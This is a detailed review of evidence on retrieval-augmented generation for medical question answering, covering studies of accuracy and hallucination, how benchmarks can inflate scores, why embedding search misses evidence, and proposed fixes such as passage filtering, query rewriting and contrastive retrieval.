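One of the first clinical evaluations of retrieval compared systems built on different models. Zakka, Chaurasia and colleagues (2023) built Almanac by connecting OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to selected medical websites, a database of passages and a calculator. Physicians graded its answers to 130 clinical questions alongside ChatGPT's. Almanac scored 18 percentage points higher on factuality, but some of that lead may come from the difference in models, a problem that also affects comparisons of commercial products. Some may also come from the grading, because the factuality score partly depended on whether an answer gave a valid source, which Almanac was designed to do. Physicians still preferred ChatGPT's answers 57% of the time, which Zakka and colleagues attribute to training that made ChatGPT sound more human.

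*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024) introduced a larger test that compares the same model with and without retrieved passages. The model reasons in writing before it answers in both conditions, so only the passages differ. The benchmark, MIRAGE, combines five existing sets of medical questions, with 7,663 questions in total according to *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025). Its toolkit, MedRAG, lets researchers change the document collection, the retriever and the language model separately.

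Retrieval raised the average score of PMC-LLaMA, a medical model with 13 billion parameters, only from 52.4% to 52.9%, but its effect differed between question sets. The model's score rose 2.1 points on a set of biomedical yes/no questions and fell 1.8 points on US medical licensing questions. Neither change is large compared with the standard errors of the individual scores, which were 1.9 and 1.4 points respectively.

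### Models with a guideline to consult

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 50 questions about the German guideline for oral cancer. Their system split the 156-page document into passages of about 400 tokens, searched them with BM25 and embeddings, reranked the best 20 and put five in the prompt. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, then compared each answer with a reference answer taken from the guideline, without being told whether the answering model had used retrieval. It rated accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged any answer that contradicted the reference or established knowledge, or that made up specifics.

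| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Hallucination without retrieval | Hallucination with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |

Across the five models, retrieving the guideline cut the share of answers with a hallucination from 42% to 4% and raised accuracy by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. It also narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst models from 0.78 points to 0.14. The two strongest models, DeepSeek and GPT-5, hallucinated far less often with retrieval, but their accuracy gains were not statistically significant, perhaps partly because they had little room to improve.

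Retrieval shortened the answers from an average of 484 words to 264, and shorter answers have fewer places for errors. After Vollmer and colleagues adjusted for length, the drop in hallucination remained, as did most of the accuracy gain (0.48 points).

The researchers also gave DeepSeek the correct section of the guideline directly, as a perfect search would. Its accuracy score reached 4.96, with no hallucinations. Ordinary retrieval had raised accuracy by only 0.36 of a possible 0.88 points, even though the search had a recall of 92% within the top five passages. The researchers conclude that the remaining errors came both from the search and from how the model used the retrieved passages.

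Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, tested Llama 3.2 11B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, so patient data stays in the hospital. They gave it 100 invented cases about iodinated contrast media, which are injected to make blood vessels and organs visible on a CT scan. A radiologist who did not know which model wrote each answer found clinically significant errors in 8% of answers without retrieval and in none with it. In one case, involving a child weighing 15 kg, the model suggested a total of 5 to 10 mL without retrieval, but with retrieval it calculated 22.5 to 30 mL from the child's weight.

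Finding no errors in 100 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The same radiologist also found no such errors in the answers of three larger cloud models without retrieval (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash), so on these cases retrieval fixed a weakness that the larger models didn't have. On average, the radiologist ranked all three above the small model with retrieval.

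### Small gains, losses and a collapse

In one study, retrieval did not clearly help models answer questions about antibiotics given before dental work to prevent infective endocarditis, a life-threatening heart infection. Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, gave models passages from the 2021 American Heart Association guideline and asked them 28 true/false questions. For three of the models, they had scores without retrieval from an earlier study. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with and without retrieval, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower with it.

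This is weak evidence of harm. None of the changes was statistically significant, and a single question is worth 3.6 points. When the prompt began with "You are an experienced dentist", GPT-4o and Gemini did better with retrieval, and only Claude did worse. The scores without retrieval are also older, so the models may have changed in between.

The researchers suggest that large models had already learned this well-known guideline in training. They also note that the guideline presents drug regimens and indications mainly in tables, which can make retrieval harder. The scoring may also have contributed, because it counted uncertain answers and refusals as wrong. One of the newer models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 42.1% with retrieval, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model could score this low if it often declined to answer because the passages didn't settle the question.

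Rewthamrongsris and colleagues cite other results that vary as widely. In one neurology study, access to documents raised GPT-4's accuracy from 60% to 87%. In another, adding content from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, changed accuracy by between −10.3% and +1.9%, depending on the model.

Challa, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation*, found that the effect of retrieval differed across three models. The models wrote fictional lung cancer records for training other models, and retrieval added two PubMed abstracts to each prompt. Software accepted a record if it filled every required field, used at least one term from a standard medical vocabulary and passed a check on its cancer stage. With retrieval, the acceptance rate rose from 87.5% to 100% for Llama-3.3-70B, stayed at 100%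 for GPT-4o and fell from 22.9% to 13.8% for ClinicalCamel-70B.

These figures measure format and consistency more than truth, and the causes of the changes are unclear. All of Llama's rejected records had failed the vocabulary check, but every record passed it in three other batches that Llama wrote without retrieval, so its gain may reflect one unusually bad baseline batch. ClinicalCamel's output contained no recognised medical term in 75 of its 160 attempts with retrieval. The prompts had included retrieved text from the start, but these failures began only around the 85th attempt, so something besides retrieval may have contributed.

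Studies also disagree about whether stronger models gain less from retrieval. In the oral cancer study they gained less, at least in accuracy. In *MRAG* (2026), a benchmark in English and Chinese, retrieval helped on all tasks and larger models gained more. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* covers 25 models, including GPT-5 and o3, and reports that diagnostic accuracy improved consistently when the system broke a question into diagnostic options and searched for evidence on each.

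A model can score low without retrieval for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. In Moëll, Farestam and Beskow's *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 52.2% on a Swedish medical exam without retrieval and 65.6% with it, while GPT-4o scored 83.2% without it. The benchmark rejects answers in the wrong format, such as those without the option's letter, so some of Gemini's gain may have come from better formatting.

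### A break-even calculation

A stronger model makes fewer errors for retrieval to correct, but it may also be better at using good passages and ignoring bad ones. A simple calculation shows how these effects combine. Let e0 be the model's error rate without retrieval, e1 its error rate when the search finds the needed evidence, and e2 its error rate when the search fails and the prompt contains unhelpful passages. If the search succeeds for a share s of questions, then

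error rate with retrieval = s · e1 + (1 − s) · e2

Retrieval helps if this is lower than e0. Provided that e2 is larger than e1, the condition becomes

s > (e2 − e0) / (e2 − e1)

The numerator is the increase in error rate caused by a failed search, and the denominator is the difference in error rate between a failed search and a successful one. As a hypothetical example, suppose a weaker model has error rates of 0.20 without retrieval, 0.08 after a successful search and 0.26 after a failed one. Its break-even point is 0.06 / 0.18, so retrieval lowers its error rate only if the search succeeds for more than a third of questions. A stronger model with error rates of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.14 in the same three cases has a break-even point of 0.04 / 0.08, or one half.

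| Share of searches that succeed | Weaker model's error rate (20% without retrieval) | Stronger model's error rate (10% without retrieval) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21.5% | 12.0% |
| 40% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 17.0% | 10.0% |
| 92% | 9.4% | 6.6% |

The same search engine would help the weaker model and harm the stronger one if its success rate were 40%. At 92%, roughly the recall in the oral cancer study, it would help both, but the weaker model would gain three times as much. This matches the pattern of accuracy gains in that study.

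The result in *MRAG* could also occur if larger models are much better at handling retrieved passages. A model that ignored unhelpful passages would have the same error rate after a failed search as without retrieval. Its break-even point would be zero, so retrieval could only help.

In practice, e1 and e2 are not fixed. A better search engine finds evidence for harder questions, on which the model may make more mistakes even when given that evidence. The formula also counts all errors equally, so a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong publication year. To estimate the three rates for a real system, researchers have to grade the search and the answer separately, as Kim and colleagues did in their Yale-led expert evaluation.

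### OpenScholar and the scientific literature

Scientific questions often need evidence from many papers. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) built *OpenScholar* to answer such questions, and *Nature* published the work in February 2026. OpenScholar's collection holds 45 million open-access papers, split into about 234 million passages of 250 words, each with its paper's title attached.

OpenScholar searches in three ways. An embedding retriever trained on scientific text finds the 100 closest passages. A language model turns the question into keywords for Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and OpenScholar takes the ten most cited papers for each keyword. A web search limited to academic sites adds ten results. A reranker then scores the candidates, gives some weight to citation counts and keeps at most three passages from any paper, which prevents one long, closely matching paper from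 filling the prompt.

The model writes a draft with citations and then up to three comments on how to improve it. Unlike Self-RAG's fixed labels, these comments are free text, such as a request to add results from other types of task. If a comment is about missing content, the model also writes a new query, and the software searches again. The model revises the draft one comment at a time. Finally, it checks for claims that need a citation but lack one, and adds the missing citations.

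Asai and colleagues tested OpenScholar on ScholarQABench, a benchmark they created with 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers also wrote 208 full answers, spending about an hour on each. OpenScholar's own 8-billion-parameter model scored higher on correctness than GPT-4o without retrieval and PaperQA2, another system for literature questions. The margins were 5% and 7% respectively in the 2024 preprint, and 6.1% and 5.5% in the *Nature* version, according to Nature Asia's press release *Computer science* (2026).

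Adding the OpenScholar pipeline to GPT-4o, without changing the model itself, improved correctness by 12%. The pipeline also includes feedback and a citation check, so retrieval alone may account for less of that gain.

Sixteen scientists also compared the systems' answers with 108 written by experts. They preferred the system's answer to the expert's 70% of the time for GPT-4o with OpenScholar, 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model, and about 32% for GPT-4o alone. The systems did especially well on coverage and organisation. Preference is a weak guide to accuracy, though, since the physicians who tested Almanac preferred the less factual system.

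In the most quoted result, GPT-4o made up references in 78 to 90% of cases when asked to cite recent literature without retrieval, while OpenScholar's citation accuracy was similar to that of human experts. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is now an old baseline, and its rate of invented references depends heavily on the task. It invented less than a third of the references in Linardon and colleagues' psychiatric reviews, and the more recent ChatGPT-5 invented less than a tenth of those it gave for orthopaedic recommendations. These tests differ too much to show a trend, but they suggest that a current model without retrieval would invent references far less often than GPT-4o did in the first test.

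The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built OpenScholar with the University of Washington and has since developed it further. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes OpenScholar as the basis for the report-writing function of the institute's research assistant, Asta, and for DR Tulu, which searches in several steps to write longer reports.

### How studies measure success

The hallucination rate in a study depends on who counts and how. In the first round of the oral cancer study, three surgeons flagged hallucinations more often in answers from a customised GPT-5 with access to the guideline (7.3%) than in Mistral's answers without retrieval (1.3%). The automated judge later found hallucinations in 36% of Mistral's answers without retrieval and 4% with it.

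The surgeons' other ratings also shifted in a second round, when the researchers removed the citations from the answers to hide which ones came from retrieval. The average accuracy rating of the customised GPT-5 rose from 3.80 to 4.78. The surgeons could still identify answers written with retrieval 98.5% of the time. Their ratings in this round agreed closely with the judge's, but the judge may share their bias. Vollmer and colleagues therefore give most weight to the measures they computed directly from the search logs.

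Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies on reducing hallucination in healthcare, 18 of which covered retrieval. They report that retrieval reduced hallucinations by 30 to 50%, but this is a range of published results, not a pooled estimate, because the studies' designs and measures differed too much for a meta-analysis. They rated only 11 of the 44 studies as high quality. Common weaknesses included small test sets and a lack of clinical validation.

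Vollmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Liu, McCoy and Wright (2025) that pooled biomedical studies and found an odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval. For a model that is right 70% of the time, this would raise accuracy to about 76%, which is much less than a 35% increase in correct answers.

Even an accurate system may not help the person using it. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues had ten dental students answer the endocarditis questions alone and then, at least a month later, with the chatbot that had scored best without the dentist prompt. The five postgraduates' average score rose from 85.0% to 86.4%, while the five undergraduates' average fell from 82.9% to 79.3%. Neither change was significant, but both groups took about 70% longer with the chatbot.

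Many researchers also write their questions from the same documents that the system searches. Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2026) did this most directly in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*. They gave GPT-3.5 the pages of an educational website and had it write 109 questions that patients and caregivers might ask. For most questions, the reference answer consisted of sentences from those pages. The system then searched the same website, and the researchers scored its output by how closely it matched the reference text. Their best retriever had an average recall of 93% within the top seven documents. This method is reasonable for choosing between retrieval settings, which was the study's purpose, but the scores are weak evidence of how well the system would answer questions from real patients.

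This design favours retrieval at every point in the break-even formula. The answer is almost always in the collection, and the search succeeds more often because the question tends to repeat the source's wording. The source also supplies the reference answer, so a model that copies the right passage is correct by definition. The test therefore measures faithfulness to the source, although scores are reported as accuracy, and a model that copies an outdated guideline would pass as easily as one that copies a current guideline.

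The model without retrieval also has to answer questions that may be hard without the document. In the oral cancer study, 17 of the 50 questions asked about evidence grades or the strength of a recommendation in one German guideline. When the researchers added 25 questions chosen from the guideline's recommendations, the average accuracy gain rose from 0.64 to 1.11 points, and even GPT-5's gain became significant. The contrast media study had a similar overlap. Radiologists revised the test cases according to guidelines that were also in the knowledge base, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped write both.

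Overlap between the test cases and the searchable collection can also inflate scores. In *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in a system that uses descriptions of seizures to predict where in the brain they began. The system retrieves similar cases with known answers and shows them to a language model. The researchers also tested a simple program that finds the most similar cases without a language model. It scored 55.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The score fell to 50.4 when they stopped identical descriptions from appearing in both the test set and the collection, and to 49.0 when they also stopped cases from the same publication from being split between the two.

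## Why does search miss the evidence an answer needs?

In the oral cancer study, the search found the needed evidence about 92% of the time, but it searched only the guideline the questions came from. Kim and colleagues tested a harder and more typical case, in which the questions came from elsewhere and the collection held tens of millions of passages. The search returned nothing relevant for 31% of the questions.

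### Grading the search separately from the answer

Kim and colleagues surveyed 29 papers on medical RAG so they could test a typical system. They used the most common retriever, MedCPT, to search PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines, textbooks and StatPearls, a set of review articles for clinicians. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered 200 questions, once with the top 16 passages and once without retrieval. Half the questions came from patients on an online consultation platform, and the rest were long cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

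Each question had a reference answer, divided into single statements. The study used the 1,925 "must-have" statements, which a correct answer can't leave out. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements. They compared every passage with every must-have statement for its question, traced the models' references back to the passages, marked each statement in the models' answers as true or false, and checked which must-have statements each answer contained.

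Three measures describe the search:

- precision@k is the share of the top k passages that are relevant, meaning that they support at least one must-have statement
- miss@k is the share of questions with no relevant passage in the top k
- coverage@k is the share of must-have statements that at least one of the top k passages supports.

In a toy case, two questions each need three statements, and search retrieves four passages for each question. The first is the apixaban question, with passages A to D from the earlier example. Its three statements are the reduced dose, the criteria for using that dose, and a warning against stopping the drug early. Passage A supports the first two, and the other passages support none. For the second question, all four passages are irrelevant.

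| Measure | Apixaban question | Second question | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision@4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 12.5% |
| Miss@4 | not a miss | a miss | 50% |
| Coverage@4 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 33% |

If the system had kept only the top two passages, precision would have doubled to 25% and coverage would have stayed the same. Adding passages can't lower coverage, but it usually lowers precision.

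These are the results for the real system with 16 passages:

| Measure | Patients' questions | Exam-style questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision@16 | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Miss@16 | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Coverage@16 | 40% | 26% | 33% |

The precision figures are generous in that a passage counted as relevant even if it only partly supported a statement. The top-ranked passage was irrelevant for 63% of the patients' questions and 82% of the exam-style ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the worse results on exam-style questions to the dense detail about history and symptoms in those questions, which can interfere with the search.

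### What poor retrieval does to the answer

The models used only some of the relevant passages they received. GPT-4o cited 49% of them, and 41% of the retrieved passages it cited were relevant. For Llama, the figures were 28% and 43%. In addition, 38% of Llama's references matched no retrieved passage, and the researchers could not verify 77% of those.

Both models did slightly worse with retrieval. The share of answers without factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share of must-have statements that the answers included fell by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 5.4 points for Llama. The next table splits the must-have statements by what happened to the evidence for them. Each cell gives the share that the model's answers included, first without retrieval and then with it.

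| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

Retrieval helped when the search found the evidence and the model used it. Otherwise, the answers left out facts that the same model had included without retrieval, presumably because the other passages distracted it. With coverage at 33%, about two-thirds of the statements were in the bottom row, so the losses there could outweigh the gains in the top row.

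The findings about the search are better supported than the finding that retrieval does harm. The experts agreed well on which passages were relevant, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but alpha was only 0.51 for whether statements were true. Each expert graded all four answers to a question, so the comparison between systems is more reliable than the absolute scores. However, GPT-4o's six-point fall amounts to 12 answers out of 200. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant passages. The experts also graded only one retriever, without a reranker.

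### Filtering the passages and rewriting the query

Kim and colleagues then tried two fixes. The first was a filter that takes the question and each passage as input and either keeps or discards the passage. Models not trained for this task did it poorly. A Llama-3.1-8B filter trained on 3,200 of the experts' relevance labels kept 66% of the relevant passages, and 59% of the passages it kept were relevant.

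The second repair was to rewrite the query. The model first works out an answer without any passages, and the system then searches with that reasoning instead of the question. This removes incidental detail from a long case and adds medical terms to a short question. On MedQA, the share of retrieved passages that the filter judged relevant rose from 13% to 32%. At least some of the missing evidence must therefore have been in the collection, but the original question was a poor query for finding it.

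The researchers tested both repairs on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows Llama's accuracy with 16 passages.

| Benchmark | No retrieval | Standard RAG | Filter only | Rewriting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 76.2% |
| MMLU (medical) | 73.8% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 79.2% | 78.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (medical) | 62.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
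| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 57.8% | 63.6% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 16.2% | 18.4% | 17.6% | 20.6% |

With both repairs, Llama scored higher than it did without retrieval on all five sets. The paper's headline gains are larger because they use the best of six passage counts. The largest gain, 12 points for Llama on MedMCQA, came with 32 passages, where standard RAG had already gained 9.2 points. GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. It gained nothing on the other three sets, where it scored at least 86% without retrieval.

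Replacing the retriever did less. Kim and colleagues also tried BM25 and a newer embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and no retriever was consistently best.

### Lay wording and lost context

Patients often describe a medical problem in words that have other meanings. One patient in the study asked, "Is poison ivy contagious between people?" The search returned passages about the DC Comics character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name, and Llama described the character. Another patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts. Both models correctly gave the duration of symptoms without retrieval, but with it they gave the length of the flu season, probably because the passages were about past epidemics.

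Translating a patient's words into clinical language can make search results more relevant, but it can also make search miss more of the evidence. *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a system that looks for evidence to answer patients' questions. When the system used the patient's own narrative as the query, 51% of what it selected was relevant. With a 15-word clinician-style query, that rose to 61%, but recall fell from 74% to about 64%. The short query left out detail that was mostly noise but sometimes led to evidence.

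A passage can also match the question but still mislead if it gives a number without its context. GPT-4o judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal without retrieval but abnormal with it, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL that did not apply to the case. When asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, it answered 400 mg. Several retrieved studies had used 400 mg as the standard single dose, but they compared formulations or tested safety in particular settings, and none looked for the safest dose.

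### Negation and numbers

Cosine similarity mostly reflects a text's topic, and a statement and its denial share a topic. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared pairs of medical phrases using three embedding models.

| Pair of phrases | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
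| "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| "Stage II cancer" and "Stage 2 cancer" | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The third model places the two opposite statements about a tumour closer together than two spellings of the same cancer stage. A search for patients without a tumour could therefore return reports of patients with one.

Embeddings also tend to lose numerical detail. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested how well they preserve it and found accuracy only slightly better than chance on average, although embedding models built on large language models did clearly better. This matters for questions like the apixaban one, where the answer depends on whether a patient weighs more or less than 60 kg.

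Medical image search also handles negation poorly. In *CXR-Retrieve* (2026), an existing model trained on chest X-rays and their reports failed all four example queries that combined or negated findings. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that further training improved retrieval for negated and composite descriptions by about 10 to 15%, with a small loss on purely positive ones, but the test set had only 70 images.

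### Documents outside the collection

Search can't find documents that aren't in its collection, and most collections are missing a lot. OpenScholar searches open-access papers, so it can't quote the full text of a paywalled article. Many medical systems search PubMed abstracts, which rarely include the full paper's dosing table or list of side effects.

*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of questions, using four retrievers and four collections. Two collections were professional (16.2 million PubMed abstracts and a set of textbooks) and two came from the public web (Yahoo Answers and a site where doctors reply to patients). Retrieval typically changed scores by only one or two points, and Yahoo Answers did about as well as the textbooks.

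Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the models' weak use of evidence is the main bottleneck, more than search quality. That fits the low citation recall in Kim and colleagues' study. But the same result would appear if all four retrievers missed the same evidence, or if none of the collections held it. The one large gain supports the idea that the evidence was never retrieved. Searching PubMed raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for overlap with the reference answer from 21.7 to 27.4 on open-ended questions that experts had written from PubMed literature.

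A well-matched collection can help current models too. In *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), physicians approved 639 questions about patients whose problems fall outside standard guidelines. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly without retrieval and up to 82% with passages from 53,617 published case reports. The questions came from those reports, so the collection always contained the answer. The researchers made the search harder by altering each patient's details and adding unrelated illnesses. But a physician with a new case may find that no one has published a similar one, or that the system can't access the report.

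### How many combinations can one vector reach?

Some questions require several documents to answer. Comparing a drug's benefits with its harms, for example, may require a trial report and a separate safety study. An embedding search then needs a single query vector that is closer to both documents than to anything else in the collection, and sometimes no such vector exists.

Embeddings of only two numbers show this most easily. Scaled to length one, they are points on a circle. Suppose four documents lie around the circle in the order A, B, C, D. A search for the top two returns the two points nearest the query, which are always neighbours, such as A and B or D and A. No query can return A and C. With a third number, the four points can form a tetrahedron, and each pair has a query that returns it.

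Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, give a general version of this limit. Let n be the number of documents and d the number of dimensions. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents there is some query that scores all of them higher than every other document, by a gap of at least 2γ. Then

number of possible sets of k documents ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

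The proof starts from the fact that query vectors for different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. These balls all fit inside one of radius 1 + γ, so dividing its volume by the volume of a small ball gives an upper limit on how many there can be.

For a gap of 0.2 and a collection of 10 million documents, an embedding needs at least 14 dimensions to make every possible pair of documents retrievable, 61 for every set of ten, and 4,257 for every set of 1,000. The last figure is slightly more than the largest embeddings in common research use. The bound therefore does not limit ordinary clinical questions, but it could matter for a systematic review that needs hundreds of papers from one query. Even then, the bound assumes that every possible set of papers must be retrievable, and nobody would ever ask for most of those sets.

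The bound is also optimistic, because Weller and colleagues ignored language and adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right answers, which no real system can do. They added documents until some pair could no longer be retrieved together. Extrapolating from these small experiments, they estimated that 768 dimensions suffice for all pairs among about 1.7 million documents, and 4,096 dimensions for about 250 million.

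The researchers built a dataset called LIMIT to test real models. It has 50,000 short documents about invented people ("Jon Durben likes Quokkas and Apples") and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes Quokkas?" Each question has two right answers, and together the questions cover nearly every pair among 46 of the documents. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the right documents in the top 100. BM25 scored close to perfect because each question shares a rare word with its right documents. When the researchers replaced those words with synonyms in a version with only the 46 documents, BM25's score fell by 89% and a Qwen3 embedding model's fell by 39%.

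Too few dimensions can't be the whole explanation. In the experiment without language, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46-document version, yet embeddings with thousands of dimensions still failed on it. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) also prove, in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, that the number of dimensions needed for the widest possible gap grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. A collection a thousand times larger therefore needs only modestly longer vectors.

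In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) attribute missed evidence to the step that turns a question into a vector. For 20 datasets, they kept the document embeddings fixed and used the known right answers to calculate a good query vector for each question. Searching with these vectors found more than 95% of the right documents on nearly every dataset, even with embeddings from a small model. Searching with vectors that trained models produced from the questions alone rarely found more than 50%.

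More training on similar questions did not close the gap. On a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to find 98% of the right documents for its training questions but found only 25% for new ones. The calculated vectors set an upper limit that no real search could be sure of reaching, because calculating them requires knowing the answers. Still, the result is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that rewriting the query more than doubled the share of relevant passages.

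A search system can instead store many vectors per document, typically one for each token, and match each word of the query with its closest counterpart. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) prove that some ranking tasks need exponentially large single vectors but only moderately sized sets of vectors. On LIMIT, a multi-vector model that Wikum and colleagues trained found 99.8% of the right documents for new questions, compared with 6.8% for the single-vector Qwen3 model. However, multi-vector search requires a much larger index. Reranking is another option. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, it answered every question correctly.

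*With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that common embedding retrievers have blind spots for particular entities, which a simple model can predict. It also cites earlier evidence that false matches increase as a collection grows, and do so faster with embeddings than with word-based search. This may help explain why searching one guideline succeeds much more often than searching PubMed.

### Normal X-rays that retrieve abnormal reports

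Two items can have similar embeddings for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. *When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that drafts chest X-ray reports. For each new image, the system finds the three most similar images among 400 earlier ones and gives their reports to LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model that takes images and text as input.

Of the 100 test images, 28 were normal, but for 24 of these, at least one of the three retrieved reports described an abnormality. Idoko and colleagues explain that the similarity of two X-ray embeddings depends mainly on anatomy and how the images were taken, and much less on whether disease is present.

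The make-up of the collection probably also contributed. If 72% of the earlier images were abnormal, as in the test set, three reports picked at random would include at least one abnormal report about 98% of the time (1 − 0.28³), or for about 27 of the 28 normal images. The search did only slightly better than this. A collection with more normal images would presumably cause fewer of these errors.

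Adding the retrieved reports doubled the model's score on a combined measure of precision and recall for clinical findings, from 0.20 to 0.40. But 76% of its drafts now contained a finding that appeared in a retrieved report and not in the radiologist's own. Coincidence would account for only 18%. Most drafts copied whole phrases, such as "right breast is absent", from another patient's report.

Discarding reports whose images fall below a similarity threshold would not work here, because any threshold would remove helpful and harmful reports alike. The similarity of the closest match always lay between 0.860 and 0.979 and had no useful relation to harm. When the researchers sorted the cases into four groups from least to most similar, the share with a copied false finding was 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%. The average similarity was slightly higher in the harmful cases (0.944) than in the harmless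 ones (0.941).

Idoko and colleagues then simulated a filter that compares findings instead of images. The filter keeps a report only if the findings shared by the report and the new image make up at least 20% of all the findings in either one. This removed 61% of the unsupported findings from the retrieved reports without losing any of the useful ones, and it kept abnormal reports away from all 28 normal images. Keeping only the most similar report did so for just 13 of them.

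The simulated filter used the true findings for the new image, which a real system doesn't have. When the researchers used the findings from the model's own draft instead, most of the useful evidence disappeared, so they recommend a separate chest X-ray classifier. The study is a pilot, and its 100 test images came from only 27 patients.

### Searching against the likely mistake

Text searches can also return evidence about the wrong disease when two diseases have similar descriptions. A woman who has never menstruated and has no uterus may have Müllerian agenesis, in which the uterus doesn't develop, or androgen insensitivity syndrome, in which the body doesn't respond to male hormones. Much of the literature covers both conditions, so a search for one tends to return the other. Rewriting the query can make this worse if the model first guesses the wrong disease.

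*Ruling Out to Rule In* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces contrastive hypothesis retrieval, which borrows from the way doctors rule out alternatives. A language model reads the question and writes two short texts. One, H⁺, describes the likely answer, and the other, H⁻, describes the most plausible wrong one. The system then scores each passage by

score = similarity to H⁺ − λ · similarity to H⁻

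where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a passage about androgen insensitivity has a similarity of 0.82 to H⁺ and 0.90 to H⁻, while one about Müllerian agenesis has 0.80 and 0.70 (invented figures). With H⁺ alone, the wrong disease ranks first. With λ = 1, the scores are −0.08 and 0.10, and the right one does.

One test question describes a man with typical signs of Parkinson's disease who improves on an antiviral drug. The answer is amantadine, an antiviral that doctors now use for Parkinson's. A search with H⁺ alone returned case reports that included drugs causing Parkinson-like symptoms, and the model chose ribavirin, a better-known antiviral. H⁻ described a viral brain infection that resembles Parkinson's. Subtracting H⁻ returned passages that named amantadine and explained both its uses.

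The researchers compared the method with five others on three sets of medical questions. The table shows average accuracy with λ = 1 and five passages per question. HyDE is the earlier method that searches with a hypothetical passage.

| Model that answers | Standard search | HyDE | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 47.7% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 48.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.9% | 54.7% | 68.1% |

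The method finds different evidence instead of reordering the same passages. In 85% of the 587 cases that it got right and HyDE got wrong, the two methods retrieved no passages in common. It also worked with BM25, raising Llama's average by 10.6 points.

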